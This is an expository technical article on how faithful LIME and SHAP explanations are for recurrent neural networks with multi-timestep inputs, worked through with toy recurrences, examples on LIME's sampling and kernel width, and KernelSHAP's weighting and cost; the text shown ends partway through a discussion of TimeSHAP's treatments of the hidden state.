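# Faithfulness of LIME and SHAP explanations for recurrent neural networks with multi-timestep inputs

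## What does it mean to explain one prediction of a recurrent network, and to do so faithfully?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two widely used methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Without examining the model's internals, both methods alter its input many times, record how the output changes, and use the results to compute a score for each part of the input. For a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence of measurements one step at a time, each score applies to a time step or to one variable at a time step. The explanation is faithful if its scores reflect what the network uses to make its prediction. Both methods can return unfaithful scores, which look much like faithful ones.

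### The network and its window

For each prediction, a recurrent network receives a window of T timesteps with D features at each step, or T × D values. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi et al., 2026) describes a river-flow model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) whose window holds 180 days of five weather variables, including rainfall and air temperature. The model uses these 900 values and 203 fixed attributes of the river basin to predict the river's flow on each of ten days.

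The network works through the window in order. In the simplest design, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, set out alongside its successors, each step computes

hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the vector of D features at step t, and hₜ is the hidden state, a vector that holds what the network has retained so far. The network learns the weight matrices W and U and the vector of constants b in training, and σ is a function that maps its input into a limited range. If the network bases its prediction on the last hidden state, an entry from early in the window can affect that prediction only through the hidden states in between.

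In this simple design the early part of the window tends to fade. Standard recurrent networks give more credit to an input the more recent it is, as Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, and the first inputs end up hidden from the final state. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, counters this with a second vector, the cell state cₜ, which it updates by

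cₜ = iₜ ⊙ zₜ + fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁

The vector zₜ is the new content available at step t, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The input gate iₜ and the forget gate fₜ contain numbers between 0 and 1. The input gate sets how much new content enters the cell state, and the forget gate sets how much old content stays. An output gate then controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 preserves about 16% of a stored value after 180 steps, while one that stays at 0.5 preserves about 0.1% after ten. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell state and blends the old hidden state with the new content directly, hₜ = uₜ ⊙ h′ₜ + (1 − uₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁, where h′ₜ is the new content and uₜ is an update gate.

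The gates complicate explanation because the network computes them from both the current input and the previous hidden state. Suppose someone raises the rainfall on day 40 of a 180-day window. This changes the hidden state for day 40 and therefore the gates on day 41, which alters how much of day 41's weather the network takes in and how much of its older memory it discards. The effect may be tiny by day 180, but in principle every later state changes. LIME and SHAP cause these knock-on changes every time they alter an input.

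Transformers, which compare the steps of a sequence directly with one another, have displaced recurrent networks in much of machine learning, but recurrence remains attractive where data keep arriving. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, built a general forecasting model around an extended LSTM because its hidden state absorbs each new stretch of data with a constant amount of computation, whereas a transformer's computation per update grows with the length of the history. Google's Flood Hub issues its river forecasts from a model with two stacked LSTM layers and a 365-day sequence. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) evaluate this model in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, and Nearing and Cohen (2026) announced the release of its code in *The next chapter in flood resilience*. ECMWF's model is at an earlier stage, and ECMWF's account of *AIFL* (2026) describes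 exploring how machine learning could complement its existing flood systems. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a brain-computer interface in which a five-layer GRU turns a participant's attempted finger movements into typed characters. Banks also use recurrent networks, and Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, adapted SHAP to sequences to explain a GRU that detects account takeovers.

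### Two ways of scoring a prediction

A local explanation describes one prediction and may not hold for the rest of the model's behaviour. The prediction must be a single number, f(x). For a classifier, this is the probability of one class; for the ECMWF model, it is the forecast for one chosen day out of the ten. An attribution is the score that the explanation gives to an entry, a timestep or a group of entries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, require only that an explanation match the model near the input being explained. A feature that matters little to the model overall may be decisive near that input, and vice versa.

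LIME's approach is to replace the model, within that neighbourhood, by something simple enough to read. It chooses the explanation

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

G is a family of simple models and g is a candidate from it, the surrogate. In practice g is nearly always linear, g(z′) = w · z′, where z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the input LIME has kept and which it has switched off. The weights w are the attributions. L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model:

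L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The sum runs over the altered inputs, where z is an altered input and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The proximity weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z moves away from x. Ribeiro and his co-authors use exp(−d²/s²), where d is the distance between z and x and s is a width that the user sets. Ω(g) penalises complexity. In the original version, it is infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights and zero otherwise, so the reader sees at most K scores.

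LIME fits a weighted linear regression to the model's own outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They propose measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered samples and showing the user that figure. Choosing how to switch off parts of a window is a further difficulty, and a considerable one for sequences.

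SHAP starts from a problem in game theory: several players earn a sum together, and each is to receive a fair share. The players here are parts of the input and the sum is the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over Lloyd Shapley's solution of 1953, which gives player i the score

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

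F is the set of all players, and |F| is the number of players. S is a coalition, a set of players that keep their real values, and the sum runs over every coalition without player i. The value v(S) is the model's output, or its average output, when all players outside S are given replacement values. The second bracket is therefore how much v changes when player i joins S. The first bracket is a weight, which with three players is 1/3 when i joins the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions containing one other player, and 1/3 when i joins both other players.

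The weights look arbitrary but have a simple origin, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make explicit in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by writing the same quantity as an average over orderings. Let the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much the output moves each time i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of those movements. In any single ordering the movements carry the output from v(∅), where every input is a replacement, to the real prediction f(x), so they must add up to the difference. Their averages do too:

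φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_|F| = f(x) − v(∅)

Shapley values sum to the prediction minus the reference output, a property called local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee prove that among explanations linear in the ones and zeros, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties: a feature missing from the input scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's scores are not generally guaranteed to have all three properties, because its designers chose the proximity weight and the penalty for other reasons.

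The uniqueness result holds for a given v, so the user must still choose the replacement values and decide whether the players are entries, whole timesteps or something coarser. Three players form only eight coalitions, but the 900 entries of the ECMWF window form about 10^271. Software therefore estimates the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, as KernelSHAP does, or groups entries together.

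### A recurrence small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one feature, a single number for its hidden state, and no squashing function:

hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

The network starts with a hidden state of zero, reads the inputs 4, 2 and 1, and returns its last hidden state. The state is 4 after the first input, 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 after the second, and 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 after the third. Unrolling the recurrence gives the output as a weighted sum of the inputs, 0.25 x₁ + 0.5 x₂ + x₃.

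| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden state | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Change in output per unit change in input | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution relative to zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row contains the sensitivities. If each measurement might be off by one unit, an error in the last matters most, because it moves the output four times as far as the same error in the first. The fourth row contains the Shapley values with zero as the replacement. Restoring the first input from 0 to 4 adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the output whichever other inputs are present. The second and third inputs add 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1. The three scores sum to 3, which is the prediction minus the reference output of zero.

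Both rows are faithful. The sensitivities show what *would change* the output, and the contributions show what *made up* the output. A reader who mistook the contributions in the fourth row for sensitivities might conclude that the network treats all timesteps alike, when it halves the weight of an input at every step. LIME can produce either row. It recovers 1, 1, 1 if the surrogate is fitted to ones and zeros, with zero as the "off" value and room for three weights, and 0.25, 0.5, 1 if the surrogate is fitted to the numerical values of the inputs.

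Contributions also depend on the value chosen to replace each input. If the replacement is 2 at every step instead of 0, the reference output becomes 3.5 and the scores become 0.5, 0 and −1. The second score is now zero because that input equals its replacement, and the third has become negative, while the sensitivities are unchanged.

In this example, each contribution is the sensitivity times the input's distance from its replacement, a rule that holds for every linear model. Gradient-based explanation methods apply the same rule to real networks; Zhao and colleagues list "gradient × input" as one such method. The rule fails in networks with squashing functions and gates. Where a squashing function has levelled off, a small change to an input may not affect the output, even though removing the input would change it a great deal.

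Adding up correctly does not prove that scores are faithful, either. The scores 3, 0, 0 also sum to 3, but they credit everything to the first step, which is wrong because setting the second input to zero lowers the output by 1.

### Faithful, plausible, stable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Earlier work had often conflated the two, and they cite the original SHAP paper as an example. In that paper, Lundberg and Lee offered agreement with human intuition, which they measured in user studies, as evidence for their method.

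LIME and SHAP can explain a network's "reasoning process" only in a limited sense, because their model-agnostic forms use only the network's inputs and outputs. A program that computed 0.25 x₁ + 0.5 x₂ + x₃ directly, with no hidden state, would receive the same scores as the recurrence above. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much existing work rests on the assumption that two models reason in the same way if they always make the same predictions. Under that assumption, the program and the recurrence should receive identical scores. Finding out what information was in the hidden state on day 40 requires other tools.

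The third property is stability. Visani and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, count LIME's explanations as stable when repeated calls under the same conditions give statistically equal results. LIME draws new random samples at every call, so its results can differ between calls. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists sampling variability as a weakness of SHAP too. A related property, usually called robustness, is whether explanations stay similar when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared explanations at nearby points of an artificial two-dimensional dataset. LIME and SHAP scores were steady for a linear classifier but varied considerably between nearby points for a non-recurrent two-layer neural network. Below, "stability" refers to repeated runs on the same model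 and input.

An explanation can have any one of the three properties and lack the other two. For example, a flood-forecasting network might take readings from a rain gauge that transmits an error code when it breaks. Gauges break in storms, so the network has learned to forecast a flood whenever the code appears in its input. If today's input window contains two of these codes, either one alone would be enough to produce the forecast.

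- One method picks a sufficient entry at random and reports it. Each report is true of the network, though it names a different code from run to run and strikes a hydrologist as absurd. It is faithful only.
- A second method picks one of the wettest recent days at random and gives it all the credit. Any hydrologist would nod, and the network did nothing of the kind. It is plausible only.
- A third always credits the air pressure on the first day of the window. It is stable only.

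Judging an explanation's faithfulness by how plausible it seems to people is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make good decisions even though every explanation would be false.

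An implausible explanation may come from a fault in the model or in the explainer. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a support vector machine that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message header. They blamed the classifier, and had good reason to, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The odd words alone would not have justified that conclusion, because blaming the model requires either knowing that the explainer is faithful or finding independent evidence of this kind.

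Disagreement between runs is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Once the players and replacement values are fixed, a Shapley value is a single number, so if two runs disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement shows much less, since the method that always credits the first day's air pressure also gives the same answer every time. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that robustness is better for disproving faithfulness than for establishing it. They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter, because any explanation shorter than the model loses something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

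### The model and the world

A faithful explanation of a network will reproduce the network's mistakes about the world. For example, the ECMWF model has no snow variable among its five daily inputs, so in a basin where snowmelt drives the spring flood, a faithful explanation cannot attribute the prediction to snow. It will attribute it to temperature, radiation or past precipitation, whichever the network has learned to use. A hydrologist may find that unsatisfying, but the problem is with the model rather than the explanation.

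Chen and colleagues show that SHAP can describe either the model or the correlations in the data, depending on how it fills in missing inputs. Marginal Shapley values draw replacements without regard to the remaining inputs, while conditional ones draw replacements that are likely given those inputs. Using survey data on 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features and left body mass index out. Marginal Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, which is correct for a feature the model doesn't use. Conditional values gave it some credit because it correlates with features the model does use, such as waist circumference.

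Whether that counts as an error depends on what the reader wants to know. A refused loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. In a logistic regression of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's features to the average, in the order that the scores suggested, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This test favours marginal scores, however, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is the effect of resetting it to its average. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model. When Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model, the conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes, because it spread credit to relevant genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones. Conditional values can also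 help auditors, because credit to a feature that the designers deliberately excluded, such as a protected characteristic, can reveal that the model is reconstructing it from the others.

All of these models were linear, and none took a sequence as input. The distinction matters more for recurrent networks, because successive measurements of one variable are often strongly correlated. If yesterday's temperature nearly determines today's, a conditional method may attribute much of the prediction to yesterday's temperature even when the network uses only today's.

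## How does LIME treat an input made of many timesteps?

LIME's software package has a tool for recurrent networks, but it flattens the window into a single table row and treats successive measurements as unrelated columns, even though they are correlated. Later versions of LIME keep stretches of the sequence together, which partly fixes this problem but requires the user to make new choices.

### From a window to a row of a table

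LIME handles inputs with many timesteps through a class named RecurrentTabularExplainer, which its documentation describes as an extension of the package's explainer for ordinary tables. The class flattens a window of 50 timesteps with 10 features each into a row of 500 columns, with the 50 values of the first feature followed by the 50 values of the second, and so on. The code in the source file *lime tabular* names each column by feature and timestep, so in daily data, rainfall on the last day becomes "rain_t-0" and rainfall on the first day "rain_t-49". A wrapper reshapes every altered row into a 50 × 10 window before passing it to the network, which still processes it as a sequence.

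The flattening can cause problems for users with categorical features, such as a code for the type of weather station, because the class passes on the column numbers of these features unchanged. Column 3, counting from 0, is the fourth feature before flattening but the first feature at the fourth timestep afterwards.

By default, the class divides the training values in each column into four bins at their quartiles, so each bin holds about a quarter of the values. It then makes 4,999 altered rows and adds the original, for 5,000 in all. For each column of an altered row, it picks a bin at random, independently of the other columns, and draws a new value from within that bin. The row's list of ones and zeros has a 1 wherever the new value lies in the same bin as the original, even though the two values may differ.

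Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, with enough samples, this procedure's scores depend only on which bins the input's values fall into. This is a serious limitation for flood forecasting. If the wettest quarter of days begins at 8 mm of rain, two windows that agree in every bin will get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if one contains a 90 mm storm where the other has a 10 mm shower.

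When binning is switched off, RecurrentTabularExplainer draws each column from a normal distribution around that column's training average, so the samples are no closer to the input than before. The package's general explainer for tables can centre the draws on the input, but this class does not offer that option.

### How local is the fit?

The proximity weights are meant to keep the fit close to the original window. With the default settings the weight of a sample is

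weight = √exp(−d² / w²) = exp(−m / 2w²)

Here m is the number of entries in a different bin from the original. It equals d² because each such entry adds 1 to the squared distance between the lists of ones and zeros. The default width w is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so for 500 columns w ≈ 16.8 and 2w² = 562.5. If the four bins are equally full, each entry has a three in four chance of landing in a different bin, so a sample changes about 375 of the 500 entries, with a standard deviation of about 10.

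| Sample | Entries in a different bin | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original window | 0 | 1 |
| Closest altered window, typically | about 340 | 0.55 |
| Middle 70% of altered windows | 365 to 385 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Middle 95% of altered windows | 356 to 394 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

The fit is hardly local, because even the closest altered window differs from the original in about two-thirds of its entries and gets barely more weight than an average one. The default works better for small tables. With four columns, the weights range from 0.41 to 1, and about one sample in twenty changes at most one column.

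When the weights are equal, Garreau and von Luxburg's result implies that an entry's score is the network's average output when that entry is in its original bin, minus its average output when the entry is in a different bin. Both averages are over windows in which most of the other entries have changed too.

The small recurrence from earlier has output 0.25 x₁ + 0.5 x₂ + x₃ and inputs 4, 2 and 1. Suppose that in the training data each input takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 4 equally often, one value per bin. The first input, 4, exceeds the average of the other three values by 3, so its score is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The second, 2, exceeds the average of its other three values by a third and scores 0.17. The third, 1, is 1 below that average and scores −1. Each score is 4/3 times the input's contribution, measured against its column's average of 1.75. Default LIME therefore returns scaled contributions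 here rather than sensitivities, and the two have opposite signs for the last input.

A narrower kernel only reweights the samples LIME has drawn, so it cannot make the fit local when none of them are near the original window. With w = 5 in the 500-column example, the original window alone carries about 26% of the total weight. With w = 3, all 4,999 altered windows together weigh about five millionths as much as the original. The surrogate is then fitted to what is effectively a single data point, which a constant fits perfectly. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg likewise describe how a very wide kernel gives a global fit, while one that is too narrow gives a constant that misses everything relevant.

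Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, saw this happen with a random forest that classified wines. At a width of 0.1 every score was zero, and moving from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. To fix this, they draw the samples at a distance that matches the chosen width. For a time series, their method fades a segment partway to zero instead of switching it off. As the width shrinks, the scores approach the gradient of the network's output with respect to this fading. At small widths, the method therefore measures how the output responds to a slight fading of each segment, which in a gated network can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. It also gives no useful scores for models whose output changes in steps, such as decision trees, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

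### Ten columns out of 500

LIME fits the surrogate by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. It reports ten columns by default. If the user asks for six or fewer, LIME selects them by adding one column at a time. Otherwise it fits all 500, keeps those with the largest weights and fits again.

Ten columns may be enough for a network that relies on a few recent readings. But a recurrent network can also respond to a slow trend or a cycle that spans dozens of steps, and then LIME has to omit most of the evidence. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) illustrates this problem using a deep time-series model and artificial data whose informative feature was a sine wave. The wave filled the series, but a single LIME run picked out only scattered timesteps, which was very misleading. The whole wave appeared only after 100 runs with different random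 seeds were combined.

A fixed-length list can also include inputs that the model does not use. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) trained logistic regressions on summary statistics of time series, most of them records of supercomputer activity. Each model used only five to nine of the recorded metrics, but on two of the four datasets LIME listed some metrics that the model did not use. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that unused columns score zero, but their proof assumes a large number of samples and no feature selection. With a limited sample, unused columns get small random scores, so LIME may list some of them when it is set to return a fixed number of columns.

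### What independent draws do to a sequence

LIME draws each column separately, which destroys the smoothness of the series. Two neighbouring values in an altered window fall into the same bin only a quarter of the time, so a feature jumps between bins about 37 times in 50 steps. A real temperature record may stay within one quarter of its range for weeks.

LIME's sampling also disrupts the order of values in the window. An altered window has a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping five particular days in their original bins, so about five samples out of 5,000 will do so. For ten days, the chance is about one in a million. If the network responds to a ten-day pattern only when all ten values are in their original bins, LIME's altered windows will almost never contain that pattern. The output then barely varies across the samples, and the ten entries that produced the prediction get scores near zero.

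Each artificial jump also affects the gates, so the hidden state at the end of an altered window reflects a history unlike anything in the training data. LIME still collects the network's real outputs, but under conditions that never occur in use.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a review, makes the same criticism of standard LIME and questions what "local" could mean in time. The neighbours of a window might be the windows just before and after it, or windows from other years with a similar recent past. Neither kind resembles LIME's samples. Ates and colleagues considered generating realistic multivariate series an open problem, so they applied LIME to summary statistics instead of raw series. Sampling these statistics independently still caused problems, because it can produce a series whose 75th percentile is lower than its median.

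### Switching segments instead of entries

The most common fix is to switch whole segments on and off. Suppose LIME cuts the 50 steps into ten segments of five. A segment that stays on keeps its original measurements in order, so short patterns survive and artificial jumps can occur only around the segments that LIME replaces. The surrogate then has ten weights instead of 500. If each segment is off half the time, about one sample in a hundred has at most one segment off, so the fit includes some windows close to the original.

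Guillemé and colleagues took this approach in 2019 with LEFTIST, a version of LIME for time-series classifiers. The TSInterpret library's *LEFTIST*, which is based on the original code, uses segments whose length and position are fixed in advance. According to its documentation, it defaults to ten equal segments and 1,000 samples, and replaces each removed segment with a straight line. *lime_timeseries*, in the DIANNA library, uses the mean instead. It defaults to one segment, so the user has to choose a larger number to see which parts of the series matter.

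The number of segments limits what the scores can show. One score for five days cannot reveal that the network used only the third. A fixed border may also cut a meaningful pattern in two, which was the main objection of Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*. They compared equal segments with five ways of letting the borders vary:

- Exponential segments grow longer towards the end of the window.
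- Three further methods use the matrix profile, a measure of how closely each short stretch of the series resembles its nearest match elsewhere. One puts borders where that measure changes sharply, and the other two group stretches with similar values.
- The last method, SAX, converts values into letters according to their level and treats each run of the same letter as a segment.

Schlegel and colleagues tested the explanations by setting the highest-scoring inputs to zero and measuring how much the forecast error changed. They divided this change by the change from altering random positions, so a score above 1 is better than chance. For an LSTM that forecast road traffic from 72 timesteps, segments with borders at sharp changes in the matrix profile scored 9.29, while exponential segments scored 0.62, worse than chance. The exponential formula puts more than half of a 72-step window into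 the last segment, so the explanation is coarsest at the recent end, where a recurrent network is often most sensitive. Equal segments worked well on air-quality windows of 24 steps. Schlegel and colleagues call these results preliminary, and almost none of the segmentations did better than chance for a non-recurrent network on the traffic data.

In *LIMESegment*, Sivill and Flach (2022) divide the series into homogeneous segments, so the data determine the borders. University of Würzburg's *lecture 5* equates this task with change-point detection, which means finding the moments when a series changes character. Sivill and Flach also designed more realistic alterations and a new definition of the neighbourhood, and they report better results than earlier adaptations of LIME on several classification tasks.

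Elaborate methods of choosing segment borders may not be worth the trouble. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) tested eight segmentations with four classifiers and found that segments of equal length were the best choice, with some exceptions. The study used SHAP, but LIME has the same problem of choosing borders. Borders that follow the data reflect the shape of the series, but the network may divide its input quite differently.

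LOMATCE, a method by Mekonnen and colleagues that *L2GTX* (2026) uses as its first stage, also alters segments but scores events. It records every rise and fall in the altered series by its start, duration and average slope, and every peak and trough by its time and height. It then groups similar events into clusters and fits the surrogate to the number of events from each cluster in each sample. A score can therefore refer to "a steep rise near the end", which no single column of a flattened window can express. The result depends on the chosen event types and the clustering, and these events cannot describe a network's use of something else, such as the average level.

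### Sampling short stretches of the sequence

LIME's original method for text treats a document as an unordered bag of words, which makes little sense for a network that reads words in sequence. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, introduce a version called LIMSSE that instead gives the network only a short substring of the document, with a random starting point and a random length of one to six words. LIMSSE does this 3,000 times and fits a linear model in which each word of the document has one weight.

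The network reads only the substring, so LIMSSE needs no replacement values for the words left out. The words in the substring keep their original order, with no gaps. LIMSSE can fit its weights to the network's score for the class in question, to the probability of that class, or only to whether the network still predicts it. In tests that included LSTMs and GRUs, Poerner and colleagues found LIMSSE to be among the most effective methods they compared.

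LIMSSE's samples stay no closer to the whole input than the tabular tool's, since they contain at most six words, a small part of most documents. Its scores measure how much evidence a word provides when the network processes it with a few neighbours and no earlier history. If a word's meaning depends on another word 20 places back, no sample contains both. A longer maximum length would include more such pairs but make it harder to separate the effects of words within a substring.

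With measurement data, a recurrent network trained only on 180-day windows may also behave oddly when given six days, even though it can process a sequence of any length. However, a 50-step window has only 285 substrings of one to six steps, so a user could run all of them and eliminate the randomness of sampling.

### What the surrogate's fit shows

The lime package returns a measure of fit, R², with every explanation. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the total variation in the network's outputs, both calculated over the weighted samples. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does no better than a constant scores 0. The documentation of ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME, advises against trusting an explanation whose surrogate predicts the model's outputs poorly.

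Evidence from Gaudel and colleagues supports using R² in this way. They tested LIME and their own variant on interpretable models whose important features they knew. The kernel width that gave the highest R² was also the one at which the explanations covered most of the important regions of the series. None of their models was recurrent, but one was a deep convolutional network that classified the light curves of stars. On that network, their variant raised the average R² from 0.44 to 0.87.

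A low R² does not always mean the scores are wrong. The recurrence above is exactly linear, and default LIME gives correct contributions for it, yet the surrogate's R² is only about 0.1. This is because each binned column contains only ones and zeros, which distinguish the original bin from the other three but not those three from one another. The limit of ten columns can also lower R². If a network's output depended equally on all 500 entries, any ten of them could account for only about 2% of its variation.

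A high R² can mislead more seriously, because it measures the surrogate's agreement with the model only on the altered windows, which may not be relevant. ELI5's documentation warns that the generated data may be too easy, or that the weights may confine the fit to an area too small to be of interest. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), also attributes unfaithful surrogates partly to samples that are not meaningful.

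An LSTM trained on smooth temperature records might keep its memory while successive temperatures are similar and clear it after a sudden jump. In the windows that RecurrentTabularExplainer generates, temperatures jump almost every day, so the forget gate would keep clearing the cell state and the output would depend on the last day or two. A linear surrogate might fit that behaviour almost perfectly and would give the first 40 days scores near zero. But in the real window, which has no jumps, those 40 days might determine most of the prediction.

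The package also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original window, which the user can compare with the network's. This comparison can reveal a large error that would hardly affect R², because the original carries only about 0.04% of the total weight in the 500-column example. A stricter test is to take real windows that resemble the original, convert them to ones and zeros with the same bins, and check whether the surrogate still predicts the network's output. If it doesn't, that would show that the surrogate describes how the network reacts to noise. A surrogate that passes could still be crediting the wrong day, because temperatures on neighbouring days are so alike that it could predict just as well.

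## How is SHAP computed for a recurrent network?

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but weights the altered windows so that the surrogate's coefficients are Shapley values. Methods designed for sequences reduce the number of coalitions by grouping entries into fewer players, and the grouping affects which timesteps get the credit. Faster methods work backwards through the network, but they must divide credit between each gate and the signal it multiplies.

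### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP describes a coalition by a list z of M ones and zeros, one for each player, and runs the network on the corresponding altered window to obtain v(z). It then finds the scores that minimise

Σ π(z) [v(z) − φ₀ − φ₁z₁ − … − φ_M z_M]²

The sum runs over all coalitions, and a coalition of k players has the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of size k. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and no penalty on complexity, the regression returns exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and for the full one. This forces the surrogate to match the network on the fully replaced window and on the real one, so the scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs.

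Suppose a network reads three timesteps. Step 2 adds 1 to the output, and steps 1 and 3 add 6, but only when both are present. A gate can produce this interaction if step 1 opens it for step 3. With the three timesteps as players, each of the six coalitions that contain some but not all of them has weight 1/3.

| Timesteps kept | Network's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
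| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 7 | 7 |

The best-fitting scores are 3, 1 and 3. These are the exact Shapley values, which split the joint effect of steps 1 and 3 equally between them. The surrogate is still off by 3 on four of the six intermediate coalitions. In KernelSHAP, a poor fit only means that the players interact, whereas in LIME it is a warning sign.

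KernelSHAP also differs from LIME in weighting coalitions symmetrically by size, whereas LIME gives the most weight to windows that resemble the original. With ten players, a coalition of one gets the same weight as a coalition of nine and 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Nearly half of the total weight falls on windows in which most players have replacement values, so the choice of those values matters a great deal.

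### Why the cost doubles with each player

Each new player doubles the number of coalitions, because every existing coalition can occur with or without it. Lundberg and Lee give the complexity of the full regression as 2^M + M³, where the second term is the work of solving for M scores. Ten players require 1,024 network runs, 20 require about a million, and 50 require about 10^15, which would take 36 years at a million runs per second. If v(z) is an average over a background set of 100 windows, the number of runs and the running time grow a hundredfold.

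Sampling coalitions avoids this computation, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, notes that the sampled estimates have bias and variance. Lundberg and Lee found KernelSHAP more accurate than earlier sampling methods for the same number of model runs, but they tested it on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one with 100.

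A recurrent network can have far more players. In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) explained a GRU variant, designed for data with missing values, that predicted how well patients would recover from brain injuries. Its input window held 62 variables for 120 hours, or 7,440 entries, and KernelSHAP took 104 seconds and about 90 GB of memory to score them. A regression with 7,440 unknowns needs at least about that many different coalitions to have a unique solution, unless it includes a penalty that favours small or zero scores. Nayebi and colleagues add that strongly dependent neighbours share their joint contribution, which leaves many small scores.

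### Three ways to treat the past

A recurrent network scores each event in a stream, such as the activity on a bank account, using only that event and the hidden state from earlier events. Bento and colleagues, who developed TimeSHAP, compare three ways for SHAP to treat that hidden state. The recurrence hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ shows how the three differ. With inputs 4, 2 and 1, its hidden state is 4 before the last step, and its output is 3.

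| Treatment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Hidden state after step 2 | Step 3 | Reference output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the hidden state | no score | no score | no score | 1 | 2 |
| Make the hidden state a player | no score | no score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alter the whole sequence | 1 | 1 | no score | 1 | 0 |

Freezing the hidden state takes little compute, since the network processes only one step for each coalition. But every coalition then includes the real history, so the history's contribution is included in the reference output and not attributed to any event. The method can also attribute too much to the newest event. If a large transfer looks suspicious only because the customer's password changed an hour earlier, removing the transfer removes all the suspicion, so the method attributes all of it to the transfer.

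Treating the hidden state as a player gives the history its own score. In the example, this score shows that memory contributed 2 of the 3 units, but not that two earlier inputs contributed 1 each. The user must also choose a replacement hidden state. A vector of zeros usually corresponds to a network that has not processed any input, while an average of many hidden states may not match any state that a real sequence would produce. In an LSTM, the cell state needs a replacement too.

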